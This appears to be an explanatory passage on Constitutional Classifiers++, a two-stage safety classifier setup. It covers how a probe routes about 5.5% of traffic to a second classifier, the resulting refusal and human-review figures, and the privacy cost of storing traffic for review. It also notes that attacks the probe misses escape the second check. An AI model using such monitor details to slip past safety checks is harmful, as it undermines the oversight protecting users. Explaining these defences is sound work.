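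In Constitutional Classifiers++, a probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% in the end. Out of 100,000 queries, about 5,500 would have been checked again and 50 refused. Refusing every query the probe sent on would have produced about 110 times as many refusals.

The second check helps because the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes. The researchers found that the probe's scores agreed less with a language-model classifier's scores than two language-model classifiers' scores agreed with each other. But the second classifier can't catch an attack that the probe misses, so the probe's threshold has to be low. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a similar arrangement for cybersecurity requests to Opus 5.

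A human reviewer may recognise a legitimate request that both classifiers would refuse, but the user has to wait, and reviewers can read only a limited number of requests. On a service with 10 million queries a day, they would have 5,000 to read each day if 0.05% were flagged and 550,000 if 5.5% were. It is therefore much more practical for them to review only the requests that still look suspicious after a second automatic check.

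Review also reduces privacy, because someone has to store the conversations. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required that all traffic be stored for 30 days, partly to find false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models' reasoning, declined to run its private test on Fable 5 under that policy. Anthropic has since announced a system in which business customers store the data and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 without Anthropic keeping their data.
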